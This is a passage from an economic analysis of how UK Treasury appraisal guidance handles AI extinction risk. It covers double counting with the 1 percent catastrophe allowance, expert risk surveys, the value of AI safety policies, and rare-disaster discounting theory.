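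An appraisal can include AI risk in either the discount rate or the benefits with the same result, provided it does so only once. Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to the discount rate has an equivalent adjustment to expected net benefits that gives the same present value. The 0.9 applies to the railway's later running costs as well as its benefits, since nobody pays for maintenance after society ends, but not to construction costs paid today. The 0.9 should also be calculated from AI's own hazard, because a forecast that allows for other catastrophes happening first slightly understates the risk from AI.

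### Does the allowance include AI?

The case for an overlap rests on what the Treasury meant L to cover. In 2003 it defined L by an event's effect on a project's returns, whatever the cause, so the definition covers an AI that ends society as well as a war. Freeman and Groom (2021) argued in *Appraisal accounting think-piece*, a paper for the Department for Transport, that L should, at least in theory, include the risk of a total failure of society, and gave a meteor strike as an example. Their argument applies equally if AI causes the failure.

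The argument that AI risk is not counted twice is that the 1 percent figure for catastrophe risk was based on British death rates, which AI did not affect, and on Newbery's 1992 estimate. The figure also stayed at 1 percent until 2026, while AI went from a minor worry to a technology whose own developers warn of extinction, so it cannot have been measuring the danger from AI.

In February 2026, HM Treasury described L as an allowance for unpredictable risks "not normally included in appraisal", which has two possible readings. One is that L stops covering AI risk when an official estimates that risk separately. The other is that L covers whatever appraisals usually leave out, even if one official includes it. The second seems better, because railway appraisals do not normally include the end of society, and L is the same for every proposal, however thorough the official. On that reading,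 L already covers an AI catastrophe for a railway, just as it covers an earthquake, so adding the risk to the appraisal would count it twice.

L therefore includes AI risk by definition, but nobody has measured how much, and the size of the error depends on the amount. If L's true extinction component is Stern's 0.1 percent, as Lowe's account for the Treasury implied, AI can make up at most that much. Even if AI made up all of it, the railway's correct value would be £33.0 million. An official who multiplied the value by 0.9 and left the rate alone would then undervalue the railway by about 3 percent, while one who left AI out on the ground that L covers it would overvalue it by about 8 percent. With a 10 percent risk over 30 years, adding AI without adjusting L is the smaller mistake.

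### How large is the risk from AI?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Ten percent in a decade is a hazard of about 1.05 percent a year, slightly more than L. If Hubinger is right, L is too small to cover AI risk, even if there were no chance of pandemics, wars or projects becoming obsolete.

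The constant rate is a simplification. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported Hubinger's caveat that the danger does not come from present models, so the hazard should be low now and higher later in the decade. The forecast also does not cover what happens after the decade. If the danger ends then, the chance of reaching year 30 is 90 percent and the railway's benefits are worth £32.1 million, as in the example. If it continues at the same rate, the chance is 73 percent and the benefits are worth £26.0 million.

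Many well-known estimates have no date, so they can't be converted into an annual hazard without assuming one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks. That would be 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year if spread over 30 years, or 0.11 to 0.22 percent if spread over a century. The article also gives no date for the 25 percent chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put on things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes in which ordinary projects such as railways keep working. Individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent.

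Panels of experts give a steadier basis for estimating AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts. They estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

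In an older survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the mean estimate of extinction within 100 years as 14.4 percent.

The table gives these figures as constant yearly hazards. The last column shows what the present value of the railway's £100 million in year 30 would be if the hazard lasted all 30 years and L contained no AI risk. Without AI risk, the present value is £35.6 million.

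| Who, and what they were estimating | Chance | Hazard per year | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: AI kills everyone | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 1.05% | Under £26.0 million |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean: extinction | 14.4% in 100 years | 0.16% | £34.0 million |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress: AI kills over a tenth of people | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | £34.1 million |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress: the same | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% | £35.3 million |

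The 2026 panel's figures are upper limits on the risk to the railway, because some survivors of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity will still want to travel. In the rapid scenario, the hazard also falls over time. The median chances are 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, which imply about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. AI systems already do more than the slow scenario allows, so the rapid figures are more useful.

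The researchers' average depends on a minority with very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes answers to another version of the 2023 question, which asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. An official who thinks every researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected benefits depend on the average chance of survival. Estimates also vary greatly with who is asked. In the same paper, people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50 percent.

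The highest published estimate is the least suitable for appraising a railway. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, that found a one-in-five chance within five years of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. This converts to about 4.5 percent a year, more than four times L. But the experts defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would meet this definition but could leave the railway running. Using 4.5 percent as the annual hazard to society would therefore treat disasters that society would survive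 as if they ended it.

The 2026 panel's estimates can also be used to split L, because its members estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. AI accounted for about 30 percent of the total in the slow scenario and 67 percent in the rapid one. The panel's total for all causes in the rapid scenario was 15 percent by 2100, or only about 0.22 percent a year, so most of the full 1 percent can't be catastrophe risk. Applying the shares to all of it would therefore attribute too much of L to AI, 0.3 to 0.67 percentage points. Applied to Stern's 0.1 percent, the shares give 0.03 to 0.07 points for AI, and the double counting comes to between 1 and 2 percent of the railway's value in year 30.

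### When AI makes the railway obsolete

AI could also ruin the railway without hurting anyone. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that by year 30 driverless cars have taken most of the passengers, so that the benefits are £40 million instead of £100 million. The expected benefit is then

0.8 × £100 million + 0.2 × £40 million = £88 million

which is worth £31.4 million today. Freeman and Groom recommended this method to the Department for Transport, which was considering a set of future scenarios with no probabilities attached. They objected that without probabilities nobody can calculate an expected benefit, and that obsolescence is just one more scenario. If the official also allows a 10 percent chance that AI ends society, the expected benefit falls to 0.9 × £88 million, or £79.2 million, worth £28.2 million today.

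Double counting is a greater danger here than with extinction. In the rough division of L given earlier, obsolescence and other unforeseen failures made up 0.68 percentage points, and extinction 0.1. An official who models everything that could make the railway fail, but still discounts at 3.5 percent, could undervalue its benefits in year 30 by up to 18 percent. The remedy is again to remove the 0.68 points from the rate.

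A smaller effect favours the railway. If driverless cars make everyone richer, the railway loses its value when an extra pound matters least. Freeman and Groom's paper for the Department for Transport illustrates this with a project whose benefits grow with the economy except in the most prosperous future, where a new technology makes it partly redundant. Close to that future, the right discount rate falls below their 2 percent rate for a riskless project. Such obsolescence is therefore a reason to expect lower benefits and, if anything, to use a lower discount rate, whereas L raised the rate.

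### When the error changes the ranking

A mistake about L matters to a decision only if it changes which projects go ahead. Suppose the railway is competing with a programme of road repairs that costs the same and brings £40 million of benefits in year 5. At 3.5 percent, the railway's benefits are worth £35.6 million and the road's £33.7 million, so the railway ranks higher. Adding the AI hazard of 0.35 percent a year reduces the railway's benefits by 10 percent, to £32.1 million, and the road's by less than 2 percent, to £33.1 million, so the road now ranks higher. The official has corrected the ranking if L contained none of that hazard, but has chosen the wrong project if L already contained all of it.

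The ranking changed because the hazard reduces later benefits by a larger proportion. Two railways that both pay off in year 30 lose the same proportion of their benefits, so their order by benefits per pound of cost stays the same. Their order by net value can still change if one costs much more. A 10 percent cut in benefits lowers the net value of a project with benefits of £100 million and costs of £70 million from £30 million to £20 million. The same cut lowers the net value of a project with benefits of £60 million and costs of £32 million from £28 million to £22 million, so the second project now ranks higher. The hazard can also make a single project near the margin fail. If the railway cost £34 million today, it would pass with benefits of £35.6 million and fail with benefits of £32.1 million.

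The effect also depends on when the risk occurs. If the whole 10 percent risk falls in the first decade, benefits in year 20 and year 50 shrink by the same proportion, and only projects that pay off within that decade become more attractive relative to the others.

In most appraisals, counting extinction twice has too small an effect to change the decision. If a railway brings the same benefit every year for 60 years, a hazard of 0.35 percent a year reduces its total present value by about 7 percent, and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year reduces it by only about 2 percent. By comparison, lowering the Treasury's growth assumption from 2 to 1.5 percent raises the value of a benefit in year 30 by 16 percent.

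Inconsistency between departments could do more harm. Because budgets are fixed, a project gains when its rivals look worse. If transport officials multiply benefits by a survival probability of 0.9 and health officials do not, hospitals will look better relative to railways, even though an AI catastrophe would end the benefits of both. Freeman and Groom oppose separate discount rates for public bodies, except where the bodies' projects differ in timing or in how their benefits move with the economy. The same principle applies to a survival probability, so the Treasury would have to set the same one for every department or set none.

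## What goes wrong when the policy being appraised would reduce the risk itself?

An official appraising a railway can treat the chance that AI ends society as fixed, but a policy to make AI safer is meant to lower that chance. If the danger appears only in the discount rate, and the official uses the same rate with and without the policy, the appraisal will place no value on preventing human extinction.

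The policy does not change how well people live in any year that society reaches, so the official compares two identical streams of benefits, discounted at the same rates.

### Comparing two futures

To get a sensible answer, the official has to value the future twice, once using the survival probabilities without the policy and once using the probabilities with it. The benefit of the policy is the difference between the two totals.

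Suppose that the lives of everyone in society are worth 1 unit a year, forever. At a constant discount rate r, their present value is 1/r. An AI catastrophe would mainly destroy lives, so the right starting point is the health discount rate of 1.5 percent, which is 0.5 percent for impatience (δ) plus the 1 percent catastrophe allowance (L). Suppose also that the policy permanently removes an AI extinction hazard of 0.5 percent a year.

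| What the official assumes | Rate without policy | Rate with policy | Value without policy | Value with policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L already contains the AI hazard | 1.5% | 1.0% | 66.7 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| The AI hazard comes on top of L | 2.0% | 1.5% | 50.0 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| The rate is the same either way | 1.5% | 1.5% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Background risk is 0.1%, and the AI hazard comes on top | 1.1% | 0.6% | 90.9 | 166.7 | 75.8 |

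The unit is one year of everyone's life at its present value, so a gain of 33.3 means the policy is worth about 33 such years.

If L already includes the AI hazard, an official who adds it again halves the policy's estimated value, from 33.3 to 16.7. The appraisal then treats the policy as removing only the added copy of the hazard. The copy in L remains, so the appraisal keeps discounting the future for a hazard the policy has eliminated.

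The size of this error depends on the rate. Where r is the Green Book rate and h is the AI hazard, the gain with the hazard counted twice, divided by the correct gain, is

(r − h) ÷ (r + h)

Counting the hazard twice gives half the correct gain at the health rate of 1.5 percent (1.0 ÷ 2.0) and three quarters of it at the standard rate of 3.5 percent (3.0 ÷ 4.0), which an official would use to value lost income. At the standard rate, the correct gain is 1/0.030 − 1/0.035, or 4.8, and double counting gives 1/0.035 − 1/0.040, or 3.6. The extra half a percentage point matters less at the standard rate because the wealth effect makes up most of that rate.

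Few policies would remove a hazard completely. If this one cut the AI hazard by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45 percent a year, the correct gain at the health rate would be 2.3, but counting the hazard twice would give 1.3.

### Which gain is right?

The choice between 33.3, 16.7 and 75.8 depends on what L contains. If the 1 percent were a sound estimate of every extinction risk including AI, the answer would be 33.3. If it were a sound estimate of every extinction risk except AI, adding the AI hazard would be correct and the answer would be 16.7.

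The guidance suggests removing AI catastrophe risk from L when appraising an AI safety policy, because HM Treasury's examples of L are disasters "not directly connected to the appraisal", and an AI catastrophe would be directly connected. But officials can't subtract the AI part of L without knowing its size.

Neither reading of the 1 percent fits its history well. Most of the figure seems to cover obsolescence, unforeseen failures and a premium for risk, none of which makes a saved life less valuable. If the true background risk is closer to Stern's 0.1 percent a year, the policy is worth 75.8. An official who adds the AI hazard to the full 1 percent gets 16.7, less than a quarter of that.

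Removing a duplicate AI hazard from L leaves most of this error uncorrected. Even the 33.3 is less than half of 75.8, because ordinary project risks in the rest of L are still counted as if they could wipe out humanity.

### Constant rates and no end date

The calculations above assume that the hazard and the discount rate stay constant forever. The Treasury's health rate falls over time, and its schedule stops at year 125. Falling rates would raise the value of distant years, but an end date would reduce it by much more.

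| Years the official counts | Gain if L contains the AI hazard | Gain if the official adds it again | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50% |
| 125 | 14.9 | 10.5 | 29% |
| 60 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 3% |

More than half of the gain comes after year 125. The Treasury normally appraises a regulation over 10 years, which leaves out over 99 percent of this policy's value. Over that period, counting the AI hazard twice instead of once hardly changes the result. Correcting the discount rate would therefore make little difference to the appraisal of an AI regulation unless the Treasury also extended the horizon.

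A constant stream of benefits also assumes a constant population. If the population shrank by 0.5 percent a year, each later year would contain fewer lives to save, and the correct gain would fall from 33.3 to 16.7. Counting the AI hazard twice causes the same loss, because a shrinking population and an extra hazard enter the sum in the same way. David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which births per woman settle at 1.66 and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

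### A danger that lasts ten years

A constant hazard suits asteroids better than AI, whose danger may pass once people learn to manage it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of year 10, and no danger from AI after that. A policy that removes the danger is worth

Gain = risk removed × present value of life after year 10

At the health rate, life after year 10 is worth 57.4, which is 66.7 times the Treasury's year-10 health discount factor of 0.8617. The policy is worth 5 percent of that, or 2.9. L does not affect the 5 percent, but it determines how much future there is to save.

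| Catastrophe allowance used | Value of life after year 10 | Gain from removing a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 57.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.5% | 90.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 157.0 | 7.8 |
| None | 190.2 | 9.5 |

If half of the 1 percent were for AI risk, the official should use the second row. Keeping the full 1 percent would understate the policy's value by more than a third, because the rate would still include an AI danger that ended in year 10.

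That error is smaller than the 50 percent error with a permanent hazard. Counting a permanent hazard twice makes the future look shorter and also makes the policy look less effective at lengthening it. With a danger that lasts a decade, the official states directly how much risk the policy removes, so L's only effect is to make the future look shorter.

The gain is also proportional to the risk removed, so cutting the chance of extinction from 5 to 4 percent is worth the same 0.57 as cutting it from 20 to 19 percent. The gain depends heavily on the risk in later centuries, but not on the risk that remains in the decade after the policy. If the official looks only 10 years ahead, the gain is zero, because every life the policy saves comes after the appraisal ends.

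### Does a more dangerous world make prevention less worthwhile?

The gain from the same policy was 75.8 when other risks were low and 16.7 when they were high. If people are likely to die in a pandemic or a nuclear war anyway, saving them from AI extends their lives by less. Thorstad has developed this point into a general challenge to the view that preventing extinction has enormous value.

His companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same extinction risk r, with no discounting for impatience. A policy that cuts this century's risk by one percentage point, without changing later risk, is then worth 0.01/r centuries. That is 5 years of human existence if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 500 years if it is 0.2 percent.

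The value of a proportional cut, unlike that of an absolute cut, doesn't depend on the starting risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. A higher risk doesn't strengthen the argument for prevention with either kind of cut, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

Thorstad applied the argument to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed that $250 billion would cut biological extinction risk by 1 percent of its level, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years with 10 billion people. In one of their three models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated the cost with a 20 percent risk of extinction from all causes in every century, and got $7,100 to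 $20,000. If the money reduced the risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000.

Thorstad's formulas match the two cases above. A permanent cut in one risk is worth the size of the cut divided by roughly the square of total risk, just as the 33.3 equals 0.005 ÷ (0.010 × 0.015). A cut in one century's risk is worth the size of the cut divided by total risk, which equals the risk removed times the value of the future.

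The Green Book's risk of 1 percent a year is far higher than the risk Thorstad's pessimists assume. Their 20 percent per century is about 0.22 percent a year, while the Treasury's rate amounts to 63 percent per century. In the simple model, removing one percentage point of this century's risk would be worth only 1.6 years of human existence at the Treasury's rate, compared with about 10.5 years at Stern's 0.1 percent a year.

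Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient and gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it. In their model, as in Freeman and Groom's argument about individual deaths, a family that replaces members who die discounts the future only for the risk of extinction.

Whether that follows depends on how much of the hazard the investment removes. Suppose δ and all other risks add up to 1 percent a year. Cutting the AI hazard by 0.1 percentage points is worth 4.8 if the hazard is 0.5 percent and 2.6 if it is 1 percent, so this policy is less valuable when the hazard is greater. But removing the hazard entirely is more valuable when the hazard is greater, worth 33.3 at 0.5 percent and 50 at 1 percent. The paradox applies to policies that can remove only a fixed amount of risk.

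### Replies to Thorstad

The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. If humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, surviving it would lead to a long and safe future. *High risk, low reward* tests this possibility. With a 20 percent risk per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human existence. The same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and 0.1 centuries if it lasts fifty.

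Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. He examines the hopes that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets, and finds none of them sufficient. Settling Mars, for example, would protect people from an asteroid but probably not from a hostile superintelligent machine. He sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks.

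The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a fixed yearly hazard is the wrong model for AI, because humanity may face the risk from superintelligence only once, during the transition to it. It adds that a benign superintelligence might then remove other threats. If so, a policy that gets society safely through the transition would lower the background risk as well as the AI risk, and an appraisal that holds L fixed would leave out that part of the benefit.

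Another reply is that an official need only believe that the future might be safe. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though it acknowledges that the figure is a subjective judgement. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if the chance of nearly eliminating extinction risk is close to zero.

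The strength of this reply depends on whether the official discounts for impatience. For example, there might be a 90 percent chance that the background risk is 1 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.01 percent.

Without δ: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090

With δ at 0.5 percent: 0.9 × 66.7 + 0.1 × 196.1 = 79.6

Without impatience, a future with a certain annual risk of 1 percent is worth 100 years of present lives, and a small chance of safety makes it worth about eleven times as much. With the Green Book's δ of 0.5 percent, the same future is worth 66.7 years, and the chance of safety adds only about a fifth. Even a perfectly safe future is then worth no more than 1/0.005, or 200 years, so the Treasury's decision to include impatience settles much of the philosophers' dispute in advance.

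The same limit applies to disagreement over Stern's figure. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought 0.1 percent a year was at least ten times too high. With δ included, lowering the figure from 0.1 to 0.01 percent raises the value of the future by 18 percent, from 166.7 to 196.1. Lowering it from the Treasury's 1 percent to Stern's 0.1 percent raises the value by 150 percent, so for a British official that choice matters much more than whether humanity might last a million years.

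### Several catastrophes at once

So far the official has appraised one policy as if everything else were fixed. But a government also has to decide about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and acting on one can change the value of acting on another. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that appraising policies to avert large catastrophes one at a time can give the wrong answer even when every estimate is correct.

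In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a later date, and each would halve consumption. The government can avert either one by giving up 35 percent of consumption today and again at the later date. The elasticity of marginal utility, μ, is 2, and there is no discounting.

People would give up 40 percent of consumption at both dates to avert one disaster while the other still threatens. Each project costs 35 percent, so an official who appraises them separately would approve both. But paying to avert one disaster leaves people poorer, and they would then give up only 33 percent of what remains to avert the other. Since that is less than 35 percent, the best choice is to avert exactly one, though averting both is still better than doing nothing.

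In their full model, disasters strike repeatedly and at random. The benefits of averting different disasters, measured in units of wellbeing, add up, but the costs multiply, which can overturn even a sensible ranking. Suppose that averting one large disaster costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption, while averting each of two smaller ones costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If the government could avert only one, it should choose the large disaster, but the best plan is to avert the two smaller ones and accept the large one.

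Martin and Pindyck applied the method to rough estimates for seven threats, including a very deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, climate catastrophe and floods, but not AI. With μ at 2, the government should avert all of them except earthquakes and climate catastrophe. With μ at 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck stress that the estimates are speculative, but which threats are worth averting can depend heavily on μ.

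The Green Book sets μ at 1. Martin and Pindyck prove that the interaction disappears at that value, so the government should avert any catastrophe whose benefit exceeds its cost. Freeman and Groom recommended a μ of 1.25, which brings some of the interaction back. The table applies both values to the example of two disasters.

| μ | Most people would pay to avert one disaster while the other remains | Most they would pay after averting the other |
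|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.25 | 32.4% | 30.3% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 33.3% |

At 1.25, separate appraisals go wrong only if each project costs between 30.3 and 32.4 percent of consumption. No AI safety programme that a British government is likely to fund comes near that. A testing scheme for AI models would take a tiny share of national consumption, so paying for it would barely change what a pound is worth. The problem could become serious for a policy such as a long worldwide halt to AI development, if the halt gave up a large part of future growth.

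Martin and Pindyck also find that background risk raises the value of averting a catastrophe, provided that μ is above 1, which is the opposite of Thorstad's result. Their disasters leave survivors who are poorer and so value each remaining pound more, whereas Thorstad's leave nobody. (They convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption, but they do not model the end of society.)

Extinction risks also interact, but in the opposite direction. Suppose that L is a true 1 percent risk of extinction, half from AI and half from pandemics. At the health rate, removing either danger alone is worth 33.3. Removing both cuts the rate from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, which is worth 200 − 66.7, or 133.3. Each policy makes the other more valuable, because people saved from AI benefit more if a pandemic does not kill them later. Appraising the two policies separately and adding the results gives 66.7, half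 of their combined value.

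## Does it matter whether people survive the catastrophe?

A risk of extinction raises the discount rate, because a pound saved does no good if nobody is alive to use it. A risk of a disaster that people survive lowers the rate, because the survivors would be poorer and an extra pound would do them more good than it would do today, so society should save more for them. The catastrophe allowance, L, is a single allowance that adds 1 percentage point to the rate for both kinds of risk, although the natural disasters and wars that the Treasury has given as examples nearly always leave survivors.

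### The opposite signs

Suppose a government can deliver £1 next year whatever happens. There is a chance p of a disaster before then. Let m be the amount of good a pound does after the disaster, compared with what it would have done without one. On average the pound does

(1 − p) × 1 + p × m = 1 + p(m − 1)

times as much good as it would in a world without disasters, so the discount rate falls by about p(m − 1). After extinction m is zero, and the rate rises by p, which agrees with the earlier derivation from survival probabilities.

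For survivors, m depends on how much they have lost. If the disaster destroys a share b of consumption, each person keeps 1 − b, and the elasticity of marginal utility, μ, makes a pound worth (1 − b)^−μ times as much to them. Averaging over the possible sizes of disaster, which economists write as E[…], gives the rare-disaster formula:

r = δ + μg − p(E[(1 − b)^−μ] − 1)

Here g is growth in years without a disaster. The formula treats the loss as permanent, with growth resuming from the lower level. The table uses Freeman and Groom's μ of 1.25 and a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster.

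| Share of consumption lost | Value of a pound afterwards | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.14 | −0.14 points |
| 30% | 1.56 | −0.56 points |
| 50% | 2.38 | −1.38 points |
| 90% | 17.8 | −16.8 points |
| Everyone dies | 0 | +1.0 point |

With δ at 0.5 percent and growth at 1.5 percent, the discount rate without any disaster risk is 2.375 percent, and £1 million in year 30 is worth about £495,000 today. The risk of a 30 percent loss raises that value to £583,000, while an equal risk of extinction cuts it to £369,000.

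Most forecasts of catastrophe combine extinction with disasters that people survive, so the sign of the net effect depends on the share of each. If the survivable disasters cut consumption by 30 percent, the two effects cancel when 36 percent of catastrophes are extinctions. That share rises to 58 percent if the survivable disasters cut consumption by half, and to 94 percent if they cut it by 90 percent.

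The argument so far concerns a pound that arrives whatever happens, but a railway would lose passengers in a disaster. If its benefits fall by the same 30 percent as consumption, and μ is 1 as in the Green Book, each remaining pound of benefit is worth 1/0.7 times as much, and the two changes cancel exactly. A survivable disaster therefore gives no reason to discount an ordinary project more heavily if it shares the economy's losses, yet L adds 1 percentage point to its annual discount rate.

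### Rietz, Barro and low interest rates

Economists developed the formula to explain financial markets. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that shares had earned far more than safe government debt, and that the standard theory could not explain the gap. Three years later Thomas Rietz proposed that investors were allowing for rare depressions, in which shares collapse and safe assets are especially valuable. Few economists accepted this, because they thought he had assumed disasters more frequent and severe than history supported.

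Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, found 60 falls of 15 percent or more in output per person across 35 countries over the century, mostly from the two world wars and the Great Depression. That is an annual rate of 1.7 percent per country. The average fall was 29 percent, and the worst, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, was 64 percent. Britain had none, once he excluded the demobilisations that followed each war.

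Including disasters of this size and frequency greatly improves the theory's predictions. With μ at 4, the model predicts a return after inflation on short-term government bills of 12.7 percent without disasters and 3.5 percent with them. The actual return was below 2 percent. The rare-disaster formula is Barro's equation for the bill rate without its adjustments for ordinary fluctuations in growth and for government default during a disaster.

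Barro used the risk of default to answer an objection that Mehra and Prescott raised against Rietz. They argued that if fear of disaster lowers interest rates, rates should have been lower before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when nuclear war seemed more likely, than after it, but they were not. Barro replied that a nuclear war would also make default on government debt very likely, "especially if it led to the end of the world". Fear of poverty lowers rates, but fear that savings will become worthless raises them, so the net effect could go either way.

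For wars that people expected to survive, Barro's evidence is mostly in the predicted direction. Expected real interest rates were low in the United States during the Civil War and both world wars, though not during Vietnam. The yield on ten-year US inflation-protected bonds averaged 3.8 percent from 1997 until August 2001, and 2.2 percent in the four years after the September 11 attacks. The bond figures are only suggestive, because some of that fall came before the attacks, which Barro thought might reflect the end of the internet boom.

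Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, pointed out that many of the disasters in such data are part of just three global events, and that the catastrophes people now fear most have little or no precedent. Nobody could have estimated the chance of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union from past nuclear wars. They instead used American market data from 1947 to 2008. From the size and lopsidedness of swings in share prices, they estimated how often shocks arrive and how large they are, and then used the extra return on shares to estimate how much people dislike risk. The result measures what investors believed, so it is useful for an unprecedented danger only if investors have thought about that danger.

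### The review's British estimates

For their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom estimated the effect for Britain. They used growth in consumption per person from 1831 to 2025 and counted any year in which consumption per person fell by more than 5 percent as a disaster. The five such years were 1916, 1917, 1921, 1940 and 2020. They then used these falls to fit the kind of curve that Pindyck and Wang used, which gives a probability to every size of loss, including losses larger than any on record. For comparison, they repeated the estimate with Barro's global figures, setting every disaster at the average loss.

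| Data | Yearly chance | Average loss | Review's change in the rate | Change by the rare-disaster formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 195 years | 2.6% | 10.4% | −0.74 points | −0.39 points |
| Britain, last 100 years | 2.0% | 13.4% | −0.77 points | −0.41 points |
| Britain, last 50 years | 2.0% | 13.1% | −0.75 points | −0.40 points |
| Barro, 35 countries | 1.7% | 29% | −1.63 points | −0.90 points |

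The last two columns differ because the review makes two deductions. For Barro's data, it subtracts 0.73 points because disasters lower average growth, and another 0.90 because a pound is worth more after a disaster. But the pound is worth more only because people have lost consumption, so the 0.90 already includes the first effect and the review counts the average loss twice. An earlier example in the same review avoids this. A 2 percent chance that consumption shrinks by 5 percent a year for a decade lowers the rate from 2.46 to 2.26 percent, and that 0.2-point fall includes the effect of lower average growth.

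The error hardly affects the outcome, because the 0.5-point adjustment that Freeman and Groom finally adopted lies between the corrected British and global figures.

The estimated reduction in the rate rises steeply with μ. Under the formula, Barro's disasters lower the rate by 0.69 percentage points if μ is 1, 1.66 if it is 2 and 3.0 if it is 3. But disasters also justify a higher rate for projects that fail in them. For a project that loses 80 percent of its benefits in a disaster, Freeman and Groom estimate the increase at 0.72 points using Barro's figures and just over 0.3 using the British ones.

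An official can learn little about AI from any of this. On the curve fitted to the last 100 years, about one disaster in 1,000 would halve British consumption, or one every 49,000 years. Anyone who thinks AI could cause a collapse on that scale this century is relying on evidence that the series cannot contain. Freeman and Groom similarly point out that disasters absent from the data for a calm period can still happen.

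### Where the formula breaks

A 1 percent yearly chance of losing 90 percent of consumption lowers the discount rate from 2.375 percent to −14.4 percent, so a guaranteed pound next year is worth £1.15 today. If the loss would be 99 percent, the same chance lowers the rate by 315 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, it instead raises the rate by 1 percentage point.

The jump comes from assuming that people can become poorer without limit and still be alive to benefit from an extra pound. Americans consumed about $41,000 each in 2017. A 90 percent loss would leave $4,100 a year, which people can live on, but a 99 percent loss would leave $410, and many would starve. At some point between those losses, a deeper disaster reduces the number of survivors instead of making each one poorer.

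Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, value deaths using the amounts people give up to avoid small risks of dying, which studies put at roughly 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption for each death prevented. They do not treat death as a fall in consumption to zero, because that would make it infinitely bad. In their example, a person consumes 1 unit in each of two periods. If μ is 2, her wellbeing is −1 per period, and a 75 percent cut in consumption in the second period lowers her wellbeing in that period to −4. As consumption approaches zero, wellbeing falls without limit. Setting the wellbeing of the dead at zero also fails, because zero is higher than −1 and she would gain by dying.

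Pandemics are also a case that the formula misses. The influenza of 1918 and 1919 killed 4 or 5 percent of people in Europe and the United States but barely changed what the survivors consumed. After such a disaster, a pound is worth about the same to each survivor, so the discount rate shouldn't change, although the railway has fewer passengers.

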